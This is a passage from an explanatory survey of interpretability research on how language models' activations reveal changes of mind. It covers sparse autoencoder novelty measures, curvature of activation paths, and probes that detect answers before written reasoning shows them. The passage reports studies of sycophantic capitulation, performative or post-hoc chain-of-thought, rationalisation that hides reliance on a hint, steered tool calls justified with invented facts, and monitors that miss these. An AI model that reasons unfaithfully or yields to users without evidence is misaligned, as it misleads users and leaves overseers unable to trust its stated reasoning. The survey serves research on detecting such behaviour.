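The split also depends on training. The two components compete to account for the same activation, and in Llama the novel one often dominated until the researchers changed how it selects features. It also dominated at a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama, which they attribute to the model discarding context it no longer needs. What counts as novel therefore depends partly on the method's design.

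### Stories, misleading sentences and dialogue

Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with clear breaks between events and label the events. They then compared the codes of pairs of tokens. In the predictable code, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events. The novel code and ordinary sparse autoencoders gave low similarities overall and tended to group tokens by word, such as one "and" with another, wherever they occurred. If a conversation has phases, such as an argument followed by an agreement, they are more likely to show up in the predictable code.

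The test closest to a change of mind used garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most people read "old man" as a phrase until "the boat" shows that "man" is a verb meaning to crew. A transformer can't go back and revise its activation for "man", so any reinterpretation has to appear at later tokens. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between subject and verb was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence in the predictable code, but differed considerably in the other codes. They conclude that the predictable code keeps the correct reading available. But that code is built by combining earlier tokens, which could make neighbouring words similar in any sentence, even one the model has misparsed. Their examples of how the tokens cluster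 are better evidence, because the predictable code grouped the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary autoencoders grouped them according to the misleading one.

If this interpretation is right, a revised understanding can appear in the component labelled predictable. The same component captured the layout of an invented grid that a model had learned entirely from context. A researcher who looks for changes only in the novel component could miss both.

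For dialogue, they used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 UltraChat conversations and the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, although they had trained the analyser on the base version. They projected the codes onto a two-dimensional map. Only the predictable code clearly separated user tokens from assistant tokens, and it also ordered them smoothly from early to late. A conversation's path across the map had a tortuosity (lower means straighter) of about 2 for the predictable code, compared with 25 to 30 for the novel code and the ordinary autoencoders.

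This evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Most of the conversations had a single turn within the 350 tokens, with the user's tokens first and the assistant's after, so a code that tracked only position would also largely separate the two roles. The predictable code combines past activations, so some smoothness is built in. A two-dimensional map also distorts distances between points that originally had thousands of coordinates.

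In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared real documents with control sequences made of sentences from different documents, which keep the continuity within sentences but not between them. After a feature became active in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, later activations stayed aligned with it for longer in the real documents. Earlier features also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only if they came from the same document. So part of what makes an activation predictable comes from the particular text.

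They also object that Temporal Feature Analysis fixes in advance which part of the code carries context. Their own method gives every feature $j$ a state $s_j$ that fades at a rate learned from the data:

$$s_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j s_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)a_j^{(t)},$$

where $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activity at the current token. With $\lambda_j=0.9$, the influence of one token halves in about 7 tokens, and with $\lambda_j=0.99$ in about 69. This adds some 16,000 parameters, compared with about a billion for the attention step in Temporal Feature Analysis at the same dictionary size, and in their comparison it rebuilt activations more accurately. For persuasion, the advantage is that a view the model adopts and keeps should show up in slow features, and a passing mention of the user's claim in fast ones. They trained on sequences of only 256 tokens, however, which is shorter than many single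 replies.

### A new combination of familiar features

The third kind of novelty needs a list of features, which a sparse autoencoder provides. Suppose feature $i$ is active in a share $p_i$ of reference tokens, feature $j$ in a share $p_j$, and both together in a share $p_{ij}$. A natural score for the pair is

$$s_{ij}=\log\frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_{ij}},$$

which is zero if the features occur together as often as chance would predict and positive if they do so less often. If each is active in 1% of a million tokens, chance predicts 100 tokens with both. If only 10 have both, the score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

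No published study appears to have used such a score to look for changes in a conversation. One obstacle is that a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million possible feature pairs, and a single token with 100 active features contains 4,950. Many pairs will be missing from any reference set by chance, so a pair's first occurrence means little by itself.

The closest tested method is the main one in Chen and colleagues' study. They grouped harmless activations into clusters by their sparse autoencoder features, because neighbouring activations tended to share a small set of them. They scored a new activation by adding up its differences from the nearest cluster's centre over a selection of features. An activation that mixes features from two clusters is far from both centres, even if each feature is common. Selecting the same frequently active features for all clusters gave an average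 score of 0.904 on the five larger models, about the same as the mixture of Gaussians. Selecting each cluster's own most frequent features seems closer to detecting odd combinations, but it reduced the average to 0.790. An activation's score also rises when a single feature is unusually strong, so a high value doesn't show that the combination was new. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also proposes using autoencoder features to detect unfamiliar inputs, on the grounds that they can show which concepts a network is activating.

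New combinations can also be an artefact of the autoencoder. Lubana and colleagues prove that two nearly identical activations can receive different sets of features if activations vary in at least as many directions as the number of features the autoencoder may use. A small, smooth movement could then look like a sudden recombination. An example of such a movement is the curved path that activations followed as the mean of a list of numbers changed. The features can be hard to interpret, too. In Shafran and colleagues' comparison, an average of 75% of the active autoencoder features had no obvious connection to the context.

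### A change of subject and a change of mind

An invented example with three coordinates is enough to show the difference between novelty and belief. The first coordinate measures talk about space, the second measures talk about cooking, and the third measures whether the model treats "Sound cannot travel through a vacuum" as true, with positive values meaning that it does. In the reference texts, all three average zero and are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 4, 1 and 1. So far in the conversation, the model has defended the statement twice, with activations (4, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1).

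In one continuation, the user asks for a soup recipe and the model's activation is (0, 4, 1). In the other, the user objects and the model gives in, with an activation of (4, 0.5, −1). The Mahalanobis distances are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{0^2}{4^2}+4^2+1^2}\approx4.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{4^2}{4^2}+0.5^2+(-1)^2}=1.5.$$

To measure how much of an activation is new within the conversation, a researcher can find the combination of the two earlier activations that is closest to it, as Lubana and colleagues did for their 80% figure. Combining the two earlier activations can produce any vector whose cooking coordinate is zero, so only that coordinate remains unexplained. The cooking coordinate accounts for $16/17$ of the squared length for the soup reply and $0.25/17.25$ for the reversal.

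| Activation | Verdict | Distance from usual | Unexplained by the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defence (4, 0, 1) | +1 | 1.4 | not applicable |
| Soup recipe (0, 4, 1) | +1 | 4.1 | 94% |
| Reversal (4, 0.5, −1) | −1 | 1.5 | 1.4% |

Novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of mind. The soup recipe is new by both measures but doesn't change the verdict, while the reversal changes the verdict and is barely more unusual than the original defence. A feature-combination score would probably also rank the recipe as more novel than the reversal, since cooking rarely occurs alongside a verdict about vacuums.

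The 1.4% depends on letting the fit combine earlier activations with any weights, including negative ones. To reproduce the reversed verdict from two positive verdicts, the fit takes 7 times the first activation minus 8 times the second. Temporal Feature Analysis aims for a weighted average of earlier activations, which can't change the sign this way. Under that method, the reversal would be predictable only if a similar pattern had already occurred, for instance at the tokens of the user's objection. That is quite likely when a model adopts a claim the user has just made, because the claim is already in the context. The activations of a model that gave in for its own reason would therefore look more novel than those of a model that repeated the user's words.

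Real activations show a similar contrast. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. A few features stayed active into later, unrelated passages, but otherwise the active features changed sharply at the joins, which did not require any change in belief.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a classifier for unsafe conversations with the Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of safe ones. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced that to 7.6%. Extremely sycophantic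 replies, which reinforce the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, stood out much less. Adding the distance raised their detection rate only from 49.9% to 53.8%.

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger model and found that sycophantic conversations lay mostly along the same line as ordinary ones. They suggest that a model can merge distinctions that did not matter in its training. This isn't a direct test of persuasion, because the sycophantic replies did not necessarily reverse an earlier answer. But it suggests that a detector of unusual activations would react more strongly to a change of language than to sycophancy.

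### Why longer texts need their own baseline

Even without a change of subject or of mind, the activations in a conversation become more varied as it gets longer. Lubana and colleagues measured this with an effective number of dimensions. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along direction $i$ at position $t$, the number is

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t)=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

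Two directions with equal shares give $1/(0.25+0.25)=2$. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the result is $1/(0.81+0.01)\approx1.2$, so a second direction that is hardly used adds little. They estimated this number from the similarities between activations at the same position in many different texts. It rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text, so the rise comes from the order of the text.

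Suppose a researcher builds the reference set from short prompts and then scores a reply 3,000 tokens into an argument. The reply may look unusual because activations that late in any text spread into directions that short prompts rarely use. The share explained by earlier activations has the opposite bias, because it tends to rise as earlier activations accumulate. An uneventful conversation could therefore appear to become more novel when compared with the reference set and less novel when compared with its own earlier activations.

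Because of these biases, the control with unrelated talk of equal length is essential, and the researcher should measure activations at the same position in both conversations. Estimating the effective number of dimensions also requires many conversations. This number describes how activations vary from one text to another, so it can't show that a particular chat has become more complex.

### The path across turns

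The measures so far score one activation at a time. A conversation also has a path, which a researcher can trace by recording one activation per turn. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, did this at the last token of each user message. If $h_t$ is the activation at turn $t$ and $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$ is the step from the previous turn, their temporal curvature is the cosine of the angle between successive steps:

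$$\kappa_t=\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

It is 1 when the path continues straight, 0 when it bends at a right angle and −1 when it doubles back. They also measured the spread of the activations up to each turn and fitted a line to these measurements. The slope of this line, which they call the variance slope, shows whether the spread was growing or shrinking.

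Liang and colleagues applied both measures to mathematics and programming problems whose details arrived over several turns, and to simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In all six combinations of task and model they compared, average curvature was higher when the model succeeded, by 0.03 to 0.15. The variance slope was also higher in successful attempts, but the difference was not statistically significant for the airline tasks. They interpret these results as a sign that failed attempts reverse direction more often and settle too early into a narrow region.

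The median curvature was negative in most of the combinations, but this doesn't by itself show that the models reversed course, because a path made of pure noise has negative curvature too. If the activations are independent draws around a fixed point with total variance $s^2$, the dot product of successive steps averages $-s^2$, because the two steps share the middle point with opposite signs. Each step has an average squared length of $2s^2$, so the cosine is about $-\tfrac12$. A value of −0.3 therefore indicates a straighter path than noise would produce.

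Length matters here too, because failed attempts tended to be longer and, as Liang and colleagues point out, a longer path accumulates more curvature and variance whether or not the model is succeeding. They therefore compare activations turn by turn, but an average over a whole attempt still includes late turns that only the longer attempts have. The plots that show each turn separately are more informative for this reason.

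They also used the measures to decide when a model should reason in writing before acting. Averaged over two models and both customer-service tasks, the success rate rose from 24.1% with no written reasoning to 39.6% when the measures triggered it. Most of this gain probably didn't come from the measures, because the triggered runs also reasoned during the first two turns, and reasoning only in those turns gave an average success rate of about 35%.

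Curvature has the same weakness as novelty for detecting a change of mind, because a new subject can bend the path as sharply as a new belief. A researcher could apply it only to the part of the activation that a truth probe uses, but that part lies on a single line, so the cosine can only be 1 or −1, and the truth margin already shows which way the verdict moved. Curvature is more useful for finding turns in the conversation that are worth examining with other methods.

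### Do different kinds of reply leave different traces?

Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, proposes that a model's activations show how it is contributing to a conversation. The essay distinguishes four modes. In mirroring, the model echoes the user's phrasing or tone. In parroting, it reproduces common formulations that add nothing to the problem. In flattering, it defers to the user's views, and in enhancing, it offers a new connection or framing that the user can develop. Vasilaki hypothesises that each mode corresponds to a pattern of activity that remains recognisable when the wording and topic change, and that a transition in the model's activity during a reply precedes the moment when the person sees the problem differently.

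The essay reports no new data. The four modes come from Vasilaki's own conversations with language models, including one in which the model suggested a framing that helped connect observations that had seemed separate. The supporting evidence is indirect and strongest for flattering. Other researchers have changed how readily a model agrees with the user by altering particular directions and attention heads. Olson and colleagues found a direction that made generated text more creative. But Schapiro and colleagues compared methods and found that the benefits of steering activations carried over less well from one creative task to another, which counts somewhat against a single pattern for having new ideas. None of this work followed a model's activity while it developed an idea with a person.

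Vasilaki proposes starting with public collections of real conversations. If an open model wrote the replies, a researcher can run the conversation through that model again to approximate its original activations, then look for patterns that recur across topics before a user expresses an insight. The researcher would then test whether these patterns improve on a text-only baseline. That baseline would be hard to beat for mirroring, because simply counting the words a reply shares with the user's message should detect much of it.

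Enhancing would be hard to identify from activations even with more data, because Vasilaki judges whether an idea is new relative to the person's understanding. The same reply can give one user an insight and tell another something familiar. If their conversations have been identical up to that point, the model's activations are identical too. Activations could at best show that a reply is of a kind that often helps people. They couldn't show whether it was new to a particular user, because the model's only evidence of what that user already knew is what the user has written.

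## When written reasoning follows an internal shift and when it does not

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, but this text may not show when a model changed its mind. After the objection about sound in a vacuum, a model might write "Wait, the user has a point about the gas between galaxies" and go on to answer yes. If its activations already favoured yes before it wrote "Wait", the sentence doesn't mark a change at that point. Performative reasoning is written deliberation that continues after the model's internal answer is settled. To detect it, researchers track which final answer the model is heading towards as it writes. Most of their experiments look for shifts within a single reply.

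### Three readings of unfinished reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion. Both models reasoned in writing about multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and predicted the model's final answer, right or wrong, from what came before the cut. They did this in three ways:

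1. An attention probe reads the activations of all the tokens so far and gives a probability for each option.
2. Forced answering ends the reasoning at the cut, inserts the beginning of an answer, and records the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D.
3. A monitor, here the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text. It names the option the reasoning seems to favour, or "N/A" if there is no sign of a preference.

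In its simplest form, an attention probe computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for each activation $h_i$ and a score $z_c$ for each option $c$:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q\cdot h_j}},\qquad z_c=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i\,(w_c\cdot h_i).$$

Training sets $q$, which determines the tokens that count most, and $w_c$, which reads the option from them.

With this pooling, the attention probe was right 88.0% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the easier questions, averaged over positions. A probe that read a single token was right 31.9% of the time, barely better than an attention probe trained on random labels (28.2%). This is probably because a model doesn't need to carry its answer forward at every token. The activation at a word like "the" may hold little more than what is needed for the next word, while the answer is stored at an earlier token from which attention can retrieve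 it. Single-token probes do work at well-chosen positions, such as the last token before the reasoning starts. A drawback of pooling is that the probe can still find an answer at earlier tokens after the model has abandoned it.

### The performativity rate

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model has not disclosed a preference it already has. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a performativity rate. Let $P(x)$ and $M(x)$ be the accuracy of the probe and the monitor after a fraction $x$ of the reasoning. The researchers fit a quadratic curve to each, take the slopes in 20 bins that each cover 5% of the reasoning, and average the difference:

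$$R=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left|P'(x_k)-M'(x_k)\right|.$$

In an invented example, the probe follows $P(x)=0.80+0.30x-0.15x^2$ and the monitor follows $M(x)=0.30+1.00x-0.35x^2$ as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The probe starts at 80% and the monitor at 30%, and both finish at 95%. Their slopes are $0.30-0.30x$ and $1.00-0.70x$, which differ by $0.70-0.40x$. The difference is 0.69 in the middle of the first bin and 0.31 in the middle of the last, and it averages 0.50 over all 20 bins.

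That is also the amount by which the gap between the curves shrank, from 0.50 to zero. The two always match when one curve is steeper throughout. A rate near zero therefore means the gap hardly changed, either because there was never a gap or because the answer was not evident from the text until the very end. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the curves as well as the rate.

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects that mostly test recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The rates were:

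| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a sharp contrast between easy and hard questions. On the harder ones, all three readings began near chance and improved together, as one would expect if the model was working the answer out as it wrote. The contrast is milder for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions was about half its rate on easy ones. Some of this may be due to the probes, which the researchers trained only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the probes averaged 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. But forced answering, which needs no training, gives the same pattern, so poor transfer can't be the whole explanation.

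We can conclude from these results that, on easy questions, much of the deliberation comes after the model already favours its final answer, but not that the activations contain anything a reader could not have worked out. The monitor's instructions not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess both lower its early accuracy. A second model that answered the exam question itself would often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer without seeing any of the reasoning.

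### Model size, model family and training

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On the easier questions, the best probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for the full model. In the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning, while in the largest it was accurate almost from the start. Early in the reasoning, the gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the smaller models. A small model may have to work through a question that a large model answers from memory, so the effects of difficulty and model size could have the same cause.

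The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the small models are built on a different network, Qwen2.5. The probes also failed at many layers in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which the researchers think may reflect unstable training. The difference between the smallest and largest models is more reliable than the ordering of the models in between.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) conclude that model family has a stronger effect than difficulty on when a model commits to an answer. They forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. It tended to come after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4, depending on the problem set, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. But they had excluded every problem that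 a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text on those problems, so both findings could be right.

Training can also affect how closely written reasoning follows an internal shift. In *Drop the Act* (2026), a length penalty produced the shortest reasoning about programming problems but raised a different measure of performativity from 0.267 to 0.374, so shorter reasoning is not necessarily more honest.

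### "Wait" and "aha"

Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake, noticed something new or need to reconsider. If such remarks are only a habit of style, they should be as common when the model is confident in its answer as when it is not. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark these remarks in DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions. They then separated out the 215 of 522 responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

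The remarks appeared 0.020 times per step in these confident responses and 0.045 times per step in the rest, which is one remark per 50 steps compared with slightly more than two. Most were reconsiderations, and explicit backtracking was rare in both groups (0.001 and 0.003 per step). The rates were higher for GPT-OSS, at 0.053 and 0.096, but the ratio between the groups was similar.

So a response with many second thoughts is more likely to come from a model that was unsure. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that they occur nearly half as often in confident responses as in others. The comparison is also between whole responses, so it doesn't show that any single "wait" coincided with an internal change. A difficult question could independently lower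 the probe's confidence and make the language more hesitant.

To test the timing, the researchers defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for written reconsiderations within ten steps of it. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones. In GPT-OSS, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on the easier questions, compared with 35% of windows with no shift. On the harder questions, reconsiderations were less common after a shift than in windows without one. The results changed considerably with other window lengths and thresholds. These results don't support a general claim about whether reconsiderations follow shifts, cause them or are unrelated to them.

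A single response can still seem to show that written reasoning follows an internal shift, or that it doesn't. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it went through all four options three times while the probe stayed above 90% on one of them. On a question about printing in Python 3, the probe had reached 90% for the answer that fits Python 2. Then the text turned to the difference between the versions, and the probe's top answer changed at around the same step. In the vacuum conversation, a researcher would look for the text and the probe changing together like this, and would need many such conversations to know whether it was typical.

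### Comparing text and activations step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation straight into the model's final output stage to show which tokens are already likely at that point. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a step, and counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text.

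The two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended much more on the problems than on the model, and ranged from 4% to 92%. The researchers then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. Of about 168,000 detections, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", which they describe as text that continues after the answer has settled.

The criterion is looser than that description. It requires a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the probability, so it also covers steps where the text has mentioned the right option and the probability stays low. About 85% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the answer did not appear in the activations at least two steps before it appeared in the text. On one set of knowledge questions, the answer tended to appear in the text first. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model firmly committed to a wrong one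 counts as uncommitted. In a closer check of 314 responses, the probability stayed above the threshold throughout the confabulated steps and averaged 0.85. The description fits those cases, but the 58% can't be taken as the share of mismatches that are performative.

Li and colleagues ran three causal tests. In one, they replaced the text of confabulated steps with other text, and accuracy hardly changed (a difference of 0.002). In another, they cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step, and accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut it off at a random step. The first result is good evidence that confabulated steps contribute little to the answer. The second is weaker evidence, because cutting at a later step leaves more of the reasoning intact.

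The third test altered the activations. If $d$ is the direction the output stage associates with the answer token, they replaced an activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this removes the part of the activation that lies along $d$. With $\alpha=10$, it replaces that part with nine times as much in the opposite direction. The test used strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the reported results are for whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the answers to 55% of 20 logic problems switched between right and wrong. But at the higher strengths, some of the output broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word. The model's output clearly depends on this direction, but it would have to for the model to write the answer at all, so the test can't show that the model had decided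 early.

A model can also need written reasoning to answer correctly even when the text doesn't show when the answer was formed. On the same logic problems, the models got almost nothing right without written reasoning and more than 94% right with it, although agreement between the text and the activations was low. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026), a model read finished reasoning before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 84.2%, and was still 83.5% with the sentences shuffled and 69.6% with all the words in random order. The model used the content of the reasoning but hardly depended on the order of the steps.

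### Tool choices before the first word of reasoning

A model that can use software tools often reasons at length about whether to call one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether the choice is already detectable in the activations before that reasoning begins. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two benchmarks, including some requests that the available tools could not handle. A logistic regression then predicted the model's choice from the activation just before the first token of reasoning.

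The probe's AUC exceeded 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and 0.90 in the fourth. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random case of one kind above a random case of the other (0.5 is guessing). Predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The prediction before the reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

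Some of this early success could come from the prompt. A request that lists no tools can only end without a call, and a text-only baseline would pick that up. The steering experiment is more informative. The researchers took the average activation before a tool call minus the average before a reply without one, and added or subtracted this vector while the model read the prompt and wrote. At the highest strengths, the choice flipped in these shares of 100 test requests:

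| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices at all, so the effect is specific to this direction.

The altered reasoning tended to justify the new choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally wrote that it could not. Under steering, it wrote the same thing and then set the volume to 100. Two other models classified the reasoning in the 62 When2Call cases where steering switched Qwen to calling a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they classified the reasoning as relying on invented facts, default values or intentions.

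The steering continued throughout the reply, so it acted on every token of the reasoning as well as on the starting point. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the choice, but not that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began. Qwen was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it answered at once (62% against 29% in the same setting), which suggests that part of the effect came through the reasoning. Many choices did not flip at any strength tested.

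### Detecting rationalisation before and after

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied models that justify an answer they took from a hint. They asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and repeated the hinted version for every option. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag in the formatting. (How models yield to a user's wrong suggestion is a subject of its own.)

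The pairing lets the researchers label each response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it keeps a different answer. Motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted answer, and the researchers kept only those whose reasoning never mentions the hint, so it can be hard to tell the two apart by reading them.

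A probe applied before any reasoning separated motivated responses from all others with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. In separating motivated responses from aligned ones, it did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the complete reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin in Qwen and Gemma and a small one in Llama. However, an AUC of 0.65 is modest, and the early probe may be detecting something simpler than an intention to rationalise. A model without a firm answer is easier to sway, so a probe that detected uncertainty would also predict switching.

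Mirtaheri and Belkin also used a probe to recover which option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen, on questions with an expert's hint, it was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% accurate at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The model could still attend to the hint's tokens in the middle, so the dip doesn't show that the hint was lost. The probe read only one token at a time, a limitation that also made single-token probes fail on DeepSeek-R1. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran no causal test, and they leave open whether the features their probes use play any part in the rationalisation.

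### A guess or a commitment?

A researcher who can decode "yes" from the activations after the vacuum objection can use it to predict the reply. That answer may already be settled, or it may only be the most likely one so far, in which case the next paragraph of reasoning could change it.

A probe is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. GPT-OSS's probe was overconfident on the harder questions, but DeepSeek-R1's probes were close to calibrated on both the easier and the harder sets. Boppana and colleagues therefore tried stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and using the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy on both sets. It saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions, with a confidence threshold of 95%, and half on the harder ones, with a threshold of 80%. So the remaining reasoning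 seldom improved the answer. But a probe can be calibrated even if it is detecting guesses that the model usually keeps, and its calibration is little evidence of what the model would do if it met a good reason to change its answer.

Models sometimes make confident guesses and then drop them. Scalena and colleagues classed a forced answer as a guess if its probability was more than halfway from the model's confidence without reasoning to its confidence at the end. In gpt-oss-20b's work on mathematics problems, many responses contained at least one such guess that differed from the final answer. These guesses had an average probability of 0.69 and nearly disappeared after the commitment boundary. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in the text before the boundary and cut off the rest, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases. When they altered 20% of the numbers only after the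 boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. This supports the idea of a real turning point, although in the second condition the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to its answer. They also acknowledge that forcing an answer makes the model commit when it might have gone on deliberating.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model's answer can be decoded before it starts reasoning and still change in response to the reasoning text. The researchers probed five small chat models at the last token before the reasoning, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On the task of spotting anachronisms, the probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 in every model. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on that task with a misleading version, every model changed its answer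 more than half the time.

Cox and colleagues also steered along the probe's direction during the reasoning. This always flipped more answers than equally large pushes at right angles to it, especially in the larger models. The right-angle pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, which is what random guessing would produce once the reasoning broke down. Neither kind of push flipped many answers in the one reasoning model they tested. So the direction influences the answer, at least in ordinary chat models. A sharper test of commitment would alter the activations only before the reasoning.

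*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar distinction in arithmetic problems. Probes could read the carry digits throughout the reasoning, but the answer favoured by the model's output stage usually settled on the correct value only near the end. Stated confidence is also an unreliable sign that a model has committed to an answer. The two had a correlation of only 0.15 in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026).

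A probe may also detect only the option the model is about to name, rather than a guess or a commitment. When the model reasons through several options, the activation just before each one must contain whatever the model needs to write its name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes at the same tokens, one for the option the model was about to mention and one for its final answer. The tokens came just before a wrong option in puzzle responses that ended correctly. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the upcoming option was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result.

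That does not hold everywhere, though it would be damaging for *Reasoning Theater* if it did. Han and colleagues applied the same type of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues to Qwen3-8B on exam questions. They found that the final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and that it was readable before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so the probe was not just solving the questions itself. The model, the task, the tokens and the probe all changed between the two experiments, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly.

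In an exploratory test on the puzzles, researchers replaced the activation just before one option with the activation from just before another. The next option the model wrote changed to match the inserted activation in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%. Similarly, a model reasoning about the vacuum objection could have "yes" in its activations because it is about to write "If the answer were yes". A researcher can check for this by training a second probe to predict the next answer the text will mention.

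## When a model gives way to a user

Suppose the user in the vacuum conversation writes only, "I still think the answer is yes." If the model then switches to yes, it shows sycophancy, which means moving toward a user's view without new evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right, because an unsupported opinion can be true and good evidence can point the wrong way. Sycophancy can be hard to separate from reasonable updating because an opinion is itself weak evidence. A sycophantic model gives that opinion too much weight, and so fails the condition of pressure independence.

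Three things could happen inside the model when it gives way:

- **Output override.** The model still computes that the answer is no, and a later step produces yes anyway.
- **Answer revision.** The user's opinion changes the answer that the model computes.
- **Separate tracking.** The model represents what the user thinks, or how the user might react, apart from the answer, and combines the two when it replies.

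With output override, the truth margin should stay positive while the reply changes, whereas with answer revision it should fall or turn negative. Separate tracking is compatible with either, because a signal about the user could override an answer or revise it. Separate tracking also predicts that a researcher should be able to remove that signal without damaging what the model knows.

### Tracing an opinion through the layers

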